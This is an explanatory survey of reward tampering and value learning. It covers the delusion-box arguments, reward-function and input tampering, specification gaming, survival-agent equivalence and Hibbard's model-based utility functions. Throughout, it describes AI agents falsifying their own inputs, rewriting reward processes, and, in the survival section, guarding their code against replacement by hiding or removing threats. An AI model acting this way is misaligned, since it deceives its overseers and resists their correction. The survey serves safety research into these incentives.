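# Value-learning agents and reward tampering

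## Agents, rewards and what it means for a learned utility to stay stable

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which designers give an agent a numerical reward for good results and leave it to find the behaviour that earns the most. The reward usually comes from a program and the sensors that feed it, often with a person who corrects the program. These are all part of the world the agent acts on, so a sufficiently capable agent may be able to raise its reward by altering them instead of doing its task.

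Value learning is one proposed remedy for reward tampering. A utility function assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each history of events, and an agent that has one tries to maximise the expected value of that number. A value learner does not know at first which utility function is right. It treats the reward signal, or some other message from people, as evidence about the function, and tries to maximise the function rather than the signal. Whether this removes the motive for tampering depends on how the learned function changes as the agent learns, gains power over its surroundings and revises its model of the world.

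### The basic agent

Most of the theory uses one simple model. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation, and the record of all actions and observations so far is its history. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives a compact version. The agent starts with a prior belief, written ρ, which assigns a probability to each program that might be generating its observations. From this follows a probability ρ(o | ha) that observation o comes next if the agent takes action a after history h. A utility function u gives every history a number between 0 and 1, and a discount weight w makes distant utilities count for less. The value of a history is then

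v(h) = w · u(h) + the largest v(ha) over all actions a,

where v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao), summed over observations o.

The value of an action is the average value of the histories it might lead to, weighted by their probability. The value of a history is its discounted utility plus the value of the best action available from there. The agent takes the action with the highest value. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every history.

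Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an idealised agent whose belief covers every computable environment, with more weight on simpler ones, and whose utility is a reward arriving from outside. No computer can run AIXI exactly (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions.

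In the basic model, an action changes only the environment, and the agent learns the effects only through its observations. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) calls this unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world it acts on. A robot with versatile limbs can usually, in principle, find a way to damage its own internals or reprogram itself.

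### Reward, fixed utility and learned utility

The model does not specify where u comes from. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates the options with a chess player.

A reward agent playing a game might receive a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, and it maximises that reward. Let B(s | a) be its probability of reaching state s by action a, and B(r | s) its probability of then observing reward r. It picks the action with the largest Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r, summed over states and rewards. A player with a fixed utility function u, which gives 1 to winning positions and −1 to losing ones, instead maximises Σ B(s | a) · u(s), which does not include the reward.

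Suppose honest play gives a 70 per cent chance of winning and a 30 per cent chance of losing, and the player could instead rewire its sensor to report 1 for ever, but would then lose the game. Honest play is worth 0.4 to both agents. Rewiring is worth 1 to the reward agent, but −1 to the agent with the fixed utility function, because the position on the board is lost.

Somebody must write a fixed utility function by hand, which is hard for a vague aim such as making humans happy. The agent also evaluates the function on its own internal representation of the world, which its designers may be unable to read if it is a neural network. Value learning, which Everitt and Hutter trace to a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey, is meant to keep the convenience of reward without giving the agent a reason to corrupt its reward signal. A value-learning chess player may not know at first which positions count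 as wins. It infers this from the rewards it receives, then tries to reach the positions it believes are good. Everitt and Hutter rate the reward agent as easy to control but prone to corrupting its signal, and the fixed-utility agent as the reverse. They rate value learning in general as "depends" on both counts, since the chess player might still corrupt its evidence so that it points to a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

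Their model also distinguishes the reward a judge issues from the reward the agent receives, which ordinary reinforcement learning treats as the same number. The judge looks at the board and issues a reward, which reaches the agent through sensors the agent may have altered. The two rewards are equal if the sensors are untouched, but if the agent has rigged them, the judge may issue −1 while the agent receives 1. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes observed reward, which the agent actually receives, from intended reward, which it would receive if the reward process worked as its designers meant.

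### Two kinds of tampering

Observed reward can differ from intended reward because the agent has changed the reward function or because it has falsified the function's input. The 2021 tampering paper gives each kind of tampering its own definition and toy world. In both worlds, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid and should bring only diamonds to a goal area.

Designers expect the reward function that the system actually runs to match the intended one, at least eventually, if certain conditions hold, for example that the agent leaves the code alone and does not interfere with the feedback that trains it. Reward function tampering occurs when the agent influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. In the toy world, the function starts out wrong and rewards rocks. Visiting a square marked "user" corrects it, and two other squares flip the reward for rocks and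 the reward for diamonds between −1 and +1. The agent that earns the most observed reward sets both to +1 and collects everything. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 per step, while the intended reward is 0.

Real systems allow cruder forms of tampering. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player execute arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable player could use it to set the score directly. An agent could also influence the people or data that update its reward function, which Everitt and colleagues count as the same kind of tampering.

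Input tampering feeds false information to the reward function without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. In their second grid, certain squares add a fake diamond or rock to the agent's field of view, and the reward function counts the fakes. The extreme case is the delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent set its own observations.

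The definition has to exclude ordinary behaviour that changes inputs, such as an agent turning its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it takes the relation between the task-relevant features and the reward function's inputs outside its intended range. Holding a photograph in front of the camera counts as tampering, even though the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it. Both definitions thus depend on what the designers intended. To determine whether an agent has tampered, one must know which part of the world serves as the reward function and what its designers took for granted, as well as the agent's actions and the states that follow.

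### Gaming a bad reward, and the word "wireheading"

An agent can collect unintended reward without touching any of this machinery. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. If the chess player's designers rewarded it for each captured piece, it might focus on capturing pieces and lose the game. The sensors would be accurate and the code unchanged, and the fault would lie in what the designers chose to reward.

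If a reward function captured the task perfectly, an agent could not game the function's content, but it could still tamper with the implementation. A reply in the comments on the LessWrong copy of DeepMind's *Specification gaming* argues that designers would still have to implement the function on correct assumptions about the environment and keep the agent from interfering with the implementation.

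Writers use these terms less consistently than the test suggests. That reply treats tampering as one part of specification gaming. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from tampering in general, yet describe input tampering as a special type of gaming in which false inputs fool the reward function. The term *reward hacking* is broader still. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) lists tampering as the most studied form of reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses reward hacking and specification gaming as synonyms, and treats the boundary between flawed rewards and exploitable environments as fuzzy.

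The meaning of "wireheading" varies between papers, even some that share authors. The word comes from experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through an implanted wire. In the 2016 self-modification paper, Everitt and colleagues use it for subverting evidence or reward that comes from the environment, and state that it is not a form of self-modification. According to the 2021 tampering paper, some writers use it for changing the reward function's source code or its output. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applies it to any interference with how rewards are computed or observed, which includes both of these uses. To interpret a proof that an agent "does not wirehead", a reader therefore needs to know which part of the reward process the proof covers.

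### Three senses of "stable"

Arguments about value learning often ask whether the agent's utility function is stable, and the word can mean at least three things.

In one sense, a learned utility function is stable if the agent does not rewrite it. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess agent that plays through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it submit a command setting its own utility to 1 in every situation. Its function is stable in this sense if the agent sees the opportunity and leaves the function alone. They note that such an agent may still alter the chess program to report high reward for games the agent has not won, because the program's output is the function's input.

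This sense of stability needs refining for a value learner, because its estimate of the right utility function is supposed to change. Suppose each new estimate simply replaced the old one as the agent's goal. An agent that foresaw this and judged the future by its present goal would have a reason to turn off its learning. For the learned utility to be stable, the way evidence changes the estimate has to stay fixed.

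That leaves room for a second kind of instability, in which the agent steers what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) use the example of a child who asks a parent which career to value and accepts the answer as final. Valuing banking will bring the child a reward of 10, and valuing medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose the easier goal by asking the mother, without changing the learning rule. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, because the agent's actions change the expected result. If the parents were certain to agree, the process would be uninfluenceable, meaning that its result would depend only on facts outside the child's control.

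A function may also stop matching what it was meant to refer to when the agent's model of the world changes. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its goal may refer to nothing. Everitt and colleagues give a smaller example in the tampering paper. One model stores 90 per cent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the pair will then encourage the opposite behaviour, although neither the function nor the environment has changed.

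De Blanc observes that AIXI avoids this last problem because it values only the input from its reward channel, and the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever model the agent adopts. But the channel is only a proxy for the outside world, which is what its designers care about, and the agent may try to manipulate the channel. An agent whose utility keeps a stable meaning in this way can therefore be exposed to reward tampering.

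### Reading incentives from a causal diagram

Many of the later arguments need a way to tell whether a design gives the agent a reason to interfere with part of its reward process. In this literature, such interference is an instrumental goal if the agent can bring it about and doing so leads to more of what the agent maximises. Everitt and colleagues look for instrumental goals with causal influence diagrams. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for a quantity the agent maximises, and a circle for any other relevant variable. Solid arrows show possible causal effects, and dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it decides.

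Influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from one of the agent's actions to its reward. In the rocks and diamonds example, the designers want the path from action to state to reward. Reward function tampering requires a path from action to reward function to reward. Input tampering requires a path from action to the link between world and sensors, then to the observation, and then to reward. A design that removes one of these paths also removes the corresponding incentive, however capable the agent is.

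*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves a formal version for diagrams with a single decision, which may be the choice of an entire policy. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if using its decision to influence X, separately from everything else the decision affects, would change its expected utility under every optimal policy. The theorem is that a diagram admits such an incentive exactly when it contains a path from the decision through X to the utility. "Admits" means that some set of numerical relationships fitting the diagram would create the incentive, but the real relationships may be different. For example, a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state lies on such a path, but the agent would gain nothing by changing it. A missing path can therefore rule out an incentive, but the presence of a path does not prove that an incentive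 exists or show how strong it would be.

Under a companion rule, if every path from an observation to the reward runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that observation is to make it more informative. A value learner with this structure might press people for clearer answers, but would have no reason to plant false ones. The rule does not exclude unpleasant ways of getting information, such as forceful interrogation.

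*Agent Incentives* applies the method to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to make users more emotional and thus more predictable. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. This removes the path from posts to reward through the user's actual opinions, and so removes the incentive to change them, though opinions may still shift as a side effect. The conclusion holds only if the diagram is accurate. If the effects of earlier posts on the user influence the model's predictions, the path still exists, even if the diagram omits it.

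## Why agents that value their own inputs would falsify them

If an agent's utility depends only on its inputs, the agent can raise that utility by changing the inputs without changing the rest of the world. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) formalized a similar idea as a thought experiment and applied it to four kinds of agent, only one of which seeks reward. They concluded that three of the four would falsify their own observations.

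Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", which they describe as less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Hibbard also notes that the arguments are not complete proofs, despite their formal notation.

### The delusion box

All four agents follow the basic model. Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, which is the world the agent is supposed to deal with, and a delusion box, which every observation from that world passes through before it reaches the agent.

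Each action consists of an ordinary action on the inner environment and a program for the box to run on the next observation. At first the program passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other program, including one that always outputs the same observation. The box stands for any real shortcut an agent might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward.

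The agent does not know at the start that its actions have two parts and has to learn this by acting. Below, p is the probability it assigns to the box existing.

### The reward-seeker's threshold

The reinforcement-learning agent's observations include a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility at each step is that reward, and all steps up to a fixed horizon count equally. If the box exists, the agent can program it to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let r be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists but the agent does not use it.

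Ring and Orseau compare the two choices on assumptions that favour honesty. If there is no box, they allow that trying to use one might earn nothing, while behaving normally might earn the maximum of 1. Per step, this gives

value of using the box ≥ p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

value of not using it ≤ p · r + (1 − p) · 1 = 1 − p(1 − r).

Using the box is certainly better once p > 1 − p(1 − r). Moving the p terms to one side gives p(2 − r) > 1, and so

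p > 1/(2 − r).

For an agent that averages 0.5 without the box, the threshold is 1/1.5, or 2/3. At p = 0.7, using the box is worth at least 0.7, and not using it is worth at most 0.65. An agent that already averages 0.9 has a threshold of about 0.91, because it has less to gain from using the box.

The formula gives the point by which the agent must have switched, but it may switch much earlier. Suppose the agent would average 0.5 by behaving normally, whether or not the box exists, and that a failed attempt to use the box would also give it 0.5. Then any p above zero would be enough to make it switch.

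The derivation does not depend on how the agent predicts its observations. As Hibbard notes, it holds for any probability distribution over histories, even if the agent uses a single probabilistic model of its environment instead of AIXI's mixture of programs. Better predictions do not remove the incentive to use the box, and may help the agent find it. Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine, a proposed design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement, would have the same incentive. Such a machine judges improvement by its utility function, and using the box increases its utility.

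### Agents that seek goals, predictions or knowledge

For a reward-seeker, the delusion box closely matches the rat experiments that gave wireheading its name. Hibbard (2013) observes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the box can only extend the idea of wireheading to the other agents, because they have no reward signal.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, which can happen only once, and each step of delay halves the value. It judges success from its observations alone, so the right sequence of observations counts as reaching the goal. Suppose the agent has confidence p that the box will work, the shortest such sequence takes k steps to play through the box, and reaching the goal honestly takes n steps. Using the box is worth at least p · 2^(−k), and honest effort is worth at most 2^(−n), so the agent uses the box if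 p > 2^(k − n). If faking success takes 3 steps and real success takes 10, the threshold is 1/128, so a confidence of less than 1 per cent is enough. A long and difficult goal makes the box more attractive. If faking success takes as long as real success, the threshold is 1, which p cannot exceed, so the argument no longer applies.

The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. Each mistake rules out at least half of the environments it still considered possible, weighted by probability, so the number of mistakes it makes depends on the prior probability of the true environment. If that probability is 1 in 1,024, the agent makes about ten mistakes before it can predict everything. But it needs fewer mistakes to learn that a box exists, because many possible environments contain one. If those environments together had a prior probability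 of 1 in 4, about two mistakes are enough. Once the agent thinks a box more likely than not, it programs the box to output a predictable sequence, which replaces the harder one coming from the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some future date. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all environments consistent with its history h. The agent gains little from the box. If it writes the output itself, that output is consistent with every environment that contains a box, so it rules out none of them. With the same illustrative numbers, the agent could never bring ρ(h) below 1/4 this way, whereas real observations could bring it down towards 1/1,024. Orseau explained in an interview that the agent already knows anything it would feed itself, so it would learn nothing new (Muehlhauser, 2013, *Laurent Orseau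 on Artificial General Intelligence*).

The statement about this agent is narrower than the others. It rules out only *consistent* use of the box, so the agent may still try the box to see how it works. It also applies to an ideal agent that already knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau only expect that an agent still learning would behave similarly. Orseau (2011) gave some support for this expectation in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* by proving that a learning version eventually behaves optimally for certain kinds of horizon.

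Orseau acknowledged in the interview that the 2011 design works only in deterministic worlds. The agent treats random noise as information, so it might watch television static forever, which Orseau accepted could be called a form of self-delusion. A delusion box that could generate random numbers would pose the same problem, because the agent could use it to produce observations that it could not predict.

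*AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017), a thesis that implements several such agents in a web browser, demonstrated the defect by putting a source of random observations next to the agent's starting square in a grid maze. Two agents that seek improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the noise. A third, which values changes in its beliefs about the world, ignored the noise and explored normally. In another maze, where only the reward dispenser was random, this third agent visited an average of 98.8 per cent of the reachable squares in 200 steps, while the other two visited 86.9 and 72.7 per cent. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter had introduced this corrected design in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) and shown that it does not count noise as information.

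Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent would avoid the delusion box, but using one would mean giving up most tasks people might want done, because its only aim is to learn. Hibbard objects that its utility function is too specialised to be a general solution.

### When the environment can change the agent's code

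So far, nothing can happen to the agent while it uses the box. Ring and Orseau drop this assumption in their second model, because a real program runs on a computer that other parts of the world can affect. The agent's code is now part of the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. An imaginary, infinitely fast device runs whatever code is there, and each action now includes proposed code for the next step.

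In "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents", Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker with a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They claim that, under certain conditions, an ideal reward-seeker with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent.

In this argument, the agent's code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The agent must already know how its environment works, and it must be able to falsify its reward without losing any information about the world, including information about the true reward. The best plan sets the reward to 1 at every step while the original code is running. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0 from then on. The reward therefore equals the survival agent's utility, which is 1 exactly when the original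 code is intact. Since both agents also have the same horizon, they choose the same actions.

A reward-seeker that has taken over its signal would therefore continue to plan, and would still have a reason to watch for threats to its code and prevent them. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might look for a safe state before using the box, and could reach one by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

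The survival agent's weakness is that it may stop exploring. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a particular action, then restores it. Once the agent assigns this environment a high enough probability, it never takes that action again. If the action later becomes harmless or useful, the agent will not find out.

The equivalence with the survival agent depends heavily on the simpleton's reward of 0. If the replacement code kept the box set to 1, the reward-seeker would lose nothing by being replaced, and might even choose a change that disabled it. In LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent that maximises utility accepts an offer of an extremely high reward on condition that it makes itself unable to choose any further actions.

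The choice of reward scale can also change what an agent prefers. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) model death as the end of all observations, which is equivalent to a reward of 0 for ever. They prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are always negative. Adding a constant to every reward can therefore reverse the agent's attitude to survival, although in ordinary reinforcement learning it would not change which policy is best. On a scale from −1 to 0, a delusion box could at best provide a constant 0, the same value as death, so an agent with such a box would have no preference between using it and dying.

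Martin and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a learning agent would be as careful as one that knows its environment. They show that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on its present course approaches zero the longer it survives, whatever the true risk. The agent may still expect other courses of action to be deadly.

### What the argument takes for granted

The threshold matters only if the agent comes to believe that the delusion box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to raise p as high as needed, but an agent that maximises reward may avoid the necessary exploration. Aslanides gave one agent a strong but false belief that the neighbouring squares were traps. It expected to lose 5 points per step in a trap and only 1 by waiting, so it stayed in its corner for the whole run. An agent like this might never find a delusion box, but it would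 also be useless for most tasks.

The agent must also be able to plan far enough ahead to reach the box. Aslanides tested this with a maze that contained one special square, from which the agent could replace all its later rewards with a number of about 10^16. The agent, which planned six steps ahead, searched for the ordinary reward dispenser until it came within six steps of the special square, then went straight there and did nothing useful afterwards. It changed course before it had ever visited the square, so its model must already have represented what the square would do. The experiment therefore supports the claim about planning but does not show how an agent would discover such an opportunity.

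Another assumption is that using the box carries no penalty. If each step of use carried a penalty c, the reward-seeker's threshold would rise to (1 + c)/(2 − r). For r = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8 instead of 2/3. If c were greater than 1 − r, honest behaviour would be better even for an agent that was certain the box existed.

A penalty for tampering can matter just as much for a trained agent that does not plan ideally. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had simulated needs that grew over time, and they earned extra reward for relieving them. One action reset all the needs at once. Because agents earned this extra reward only for reducing their needs, it could total no more than 0.75 per episode, however often they used the reset. Metoyer calculated that the best policy would use the reset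 once or twice and still reach the goal. But agents with the reset learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, against 71 of 80 without it, and their behaviour stayed close to random. With a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset, agents learned the task in every run. Ring and Orseau's box gives the maximum reward at every step without limit, so an ideal reward-seeker loses nothing by abandoning the task. Metoyer's agents abandoned their task even though they lost reward by doing so, which an argument about ideal agents would not have predicted.

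Finally, the argument assumes that the agent has complete control over its inputs. Whether using this control harms the agent depends on how much accurate information it still needs. The reward-seeker can change only the reward in each observation, so it can delude itself and still plan with accurate information. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace the observations themselves, so they lose track of the real environment. This does them no harm while nothing threatens them. Once the environment can change their code, they need to detect threats, which gives them a reason to delay using the box or to use it less. Ring and Orseau call the prediction-seeker's position a "cruel dilemma" because the agent must gather information to live longer, but new information causes prediction errors.

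The reward-seeker avoids this conflict only because it receives its reward separately from its other information. If a program calculated the reward from the agent's camera image, and the agent could alter only the image, the reward-seeker would also have to give up its view of the world to raise its reward.

Ring and Orseau define the reward-seeker's utility as its reward, so it seeks reward by definition. Whether training with rewards would produce an agent that values reward is a separate question, but Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that no observation could refute an agent's hypothesis that the reward itself is the goal. Hibbard responds to the delusion box by changing the definition of utility so that the agent calculates it from a learned model of the world and no longer gains by deceiving its own sensors.

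## Hibbard's proposal: utility computed from a learned model of the world

Hibbard drew on human motivation for the idea of a *model-based utility function*, which assigns value to the world an agent infers from its observations instead of to the observations themselves. A dog owner whose dogs are out of sight may believe they are resting happily in the kitchen, and may care whether this is true. The belief comes from past observations, but the owner values the dogs' happiness, and so has a reason to avoid anything that would give a false picture of it. Watching a film does no harm, because the owner knows it is make-believe and does not use it to update beliefs about the real dogs.

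### From a history to a utility

The agent begins by choosing a model of its environment. A model is a program q that takes in the agent's actions and produces observations, possibly with some randomness. After history h, the agent chooses

q = the program with the largest P(h | q) · ρ(q).

P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h, given the actions in h. For example, if q ignores the actions and outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, the observations 1, 0, 1 have probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The other factor, ρ(q), is the agent's prior belief in q. Hibbard sets it to 2^(−length of q), so it halves with each extra bit. A program one bit longer than another is therefore chosen over it only if it makes the history more than twice as probable. By Bayes' theorem, the program with the largest P(h | q)ρ(q) is the most probable explanation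 of the history.

A program also has internal states, which can represent parts of the world that the agent does not observe. Let z be one possible history of these states. The utility of h is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z), summed over all z.

P(z | h, q) is the probability that the model went through the states z, given the actions and observations in h. u(h, z) is the utility if those were the true states. So u(h) is the average utility over all the sequences of states the world might have gone through, weighted by their probability under the model.

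One of Hibbard's sample utility functions is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent's model gives Smith a 0.8 chance of being healthy, and a thermometer reads normal 90 per cent of the time if he is healthy and 30 per cent of the time if he is ill. The probability that he is healthy and the reading is normal is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the probability that he is ill and the reading is normal is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. After a normal reading, the probability that he is healthy, and therefore the utility, is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.06), or about 0.92.

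Now suppose the agent rigs the thermometer to show a normal reading. The history includes that action, so the model predicts a normal reading whether Smith is healthy or ill. The reading is therefore no evidence of his health, and the utility stays at 0.8. Rigging the thermometer fails to raise the utility only because the utility depends on actions as well as observations, unlike the utilities of Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker and goal-seeker.

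Hibbard prefers a single program with built-in randomness to AIXI's mixture of programs because the single program describes a world that involves chance more simply. The delusion-box argument applies to both, so any protection has to come from how the agent computes utility.

The proposal does not let designers express new goals. The function u still gives every history a number, so the agent fits the basic model. In the tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent's beliefs contain no more information than the history they summarise, so a reward function that reads the whole history could capture any task that one reading the beliefs can. A LessWrong post, *Save the princess: a tale of AIXI and utility*, proves a similar equivalence for a version of AIXI. The proposal may, however, change how hard the function is to write. It is easier to describe Smith's health than to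 list every sequence of actions and readings that would indicate it. Everitt and colleagues leave it to future experiments to determine which kind of function is easier to design or train.

### Finding the specification in the model

The agent needs a utility function before it has learned the model that the function will use. This is no problem in chess, where designers know the rules and can program the model themselves. In the physical world, designers know a good deal about the environment but not enough to program a full model of it. Hibbard proposes that they write a specification in advance, which the agent later matches to some structure in its learned model. The specification might contain text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. A specification of a person might include a name, an address and photographs. Hibbard assumes that an algorithm can do the matching but does not provide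 one.

Until step M, the agent follows a training utility function that motivates it to learn about its environment. It then switches to the model-based function. Designers could choose M in advance, or the agent could switch once its predictions are accurate enough. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the agent could train with the utility function of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker, which gains little from a delusion box. In many real settings the agent should keep learning after the switch, perhaps by alternating between the two functions.

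No known algorithm finds the most probable program in general, so a real agent would have to search a limited set of programs or accept an approximation. Hibbard shows that the utility can then be computed in finite time if the model has finitely many states and the matching algorithm always stops.

Hibbard's method cannot work if the designers know nothing about the environment, because they would have nothing to specify. He replies that other designs have the same difficulty. A goal-seeker's designers must know which observations indicate success, and a reward-seeker's designers must know that the environment will reward the right behaviour.

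### A hidden value that lasts four steps

Hibbard tests the design on two toy environments whose variables are all either true or false. In the simpler one, which comes second in the paper, the agent has to predict a variable s. The environment gives s a random value, keeps it for four steps and then draws again. Two other hidden variables, r and v, do the counting:

- r changes at every step, from true to false or from false to true.
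- v becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step, and false otherwise.
- s keeps its value if r or v was true at the previous step, and takes a random value if both were false.

The agent's action has three parts: a bet a on the next value of s, a choice b of whether to switch on a delusion box, and a value c for the box to display. The agent's observation o equals s when the box is off and c when it is on. The specification gives a utility of 1 if the previous bet matches "the environment variable that is observed", and 0 otherwise.

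For this to work, the agent has to learn that o and s are different. During training, it can wait for o to change, use the box to display the opposite value for a step or two, and then switch the box off. The observation then returns to its earlier value. Something other than o must have stored that value, so the model needs a separate variable for it, and the specification matches that variable.

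The agent can then work out how often its bets will succeed.

| r and v now | Next value of s | Chance of a correct bet with the box off | Chance with the box always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| both false | random | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| only r true | unchanged | 1 | 0.5 |
| only v true | unchanged | 1 | 0.5 |
| both true | unchanged | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | | **0.875** | **0.5** |

With the box off, the agent knows the current value of s and can predict the next one on three steps out of four, for an average utility of (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.875. With the box always on, it never sees s and has to guess. Observing s has the higher expected utility, so the agent does not leave the box on.

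The 0.875 figure assumes the agent sees the current value before it bets on the next one. In the basic model, the agent acts before it observes at each step, so its information would be one step older. It could then be certain on only two steps out of four and would average 0.75, which is still better than guessing.

Hibbard compares accurate observation only with permanent delusion, but occasional delusion would not make this agent's bets any worse. After the agent has seen a new value of s, it knows what s will be for the rest of the four steps, so it could use the box to display anything on the other three. The agent therefore has a reason to protect the observations it needs, but no reason to keep its sensors accurate the rest of the time.

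### A hidden value with occasional errors

In Hibbard's other example, the agent bets on a variable, r, that it never observes directly. The environment again has three variables, s, r and v, but they follow different rules. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. With probability 0.99, s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01, it takes the opposite value. The agent sees s and v unless it uses a delusion box to replace both readings. Its utility is 1 if its bet matches r.

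As long as no error occurs, the two visible variables usually repeat a sequence of seven pairs of values. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so something else must record the position in the sequence. Hibbard wrote a short program to check whether any other equally simple set of rules would produce the same sequence. Of the 1,458 candidates it tried, only the correct rules did. The agent might still learn a wrong model if, for example, the random errors happened to coincide with one of its actions. Hibbard argues that this is very unlikely after enough training.

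If the agent gives r a probability P of being true, a bet on "true" has an expected value of P and one on "false" has 1 − P. An agent that is 99 per cent sure can expect 0.99, and one that thinks true and false equally likely can expect 0.5. Hibbard's 2015 book gives these two figures as the agent's accuracy with the box off and on, respectively.

Under these rules, an honest agent can be right every time, because r is the previous value of s, which the agent has just seen. If it used the box for one step, it would have to calculate that value from earlier ones and would be wrong 1 per cent of the time. If it left the box on permanently, the errors would build up until it was only guessing. In this environment, unlike the one with four-step values, even brief self-delusion lowers expected utility.

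### Why blurred beliefs cost the agent utility

Hibbard's general explanation is that the agent must "sharpen the probabilities" in the formula for u(h), and can do so only by observing its environment. In both examples, the utility is a score for a correct guess, so sharper beliefs raise the utility directly. With most goals, sharper beliefs help only by improving the agent's later decisions.

John Smith's thermometer illustrates the difference. Before the agent looks at it, the expected utility is 0.8. A normal reading (probability 0.78) would raise this to about 0.92, and an abnormal reading (probability 0.22) would lower it to about 0.36. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.8, so the agent cannot expect to gain just by looking.

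Now suppose a treatment would cure Smith if he is ill but make him ill if he is healthy. Without a reading, the agent does best by doing nothing, which is worth 0.8. With a reading from an unrigged thermometer, it can treat Smith if the reading is abnormal and do nothing if it is normal. Smith then ends up healthy if he was healthy and the reading was normal (0.72), or if he was ill and the reading was abnormal (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14), for a total of 0.86. Rigging the thermometer would lose the extra 0.06.

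If there were no treatment, rigging the thermometer would not change the agent's utility. An agent that seeks reward for normal readings would gain from rigging it whether or not a treatment existed.

An agent that computes utility from its model of the world can value things it never sees, and may even have a good reason not to look at them. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes an imaginary AI that wants to make paperclips inside a closed box, using machinery that it controls with levers. It can open a shutter to see the result, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. The best plan is to open the shutter occasionally while learning how the levers work, and otherwise to keep it closed. An agent that valued the sight of paperclips would have to keep opening the shutter.

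### Where the argument can fail

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove that any broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. Both environments are also small enough for the agent to learn almost perfectly. In both, the agent's actions can change its observations but not the environment, so the examples do not test an agent that has to change the world to achieve its goal. Hibbard separately proves that an agent would not rewrite its utility function, but this proof applies to utility functions of any kind.

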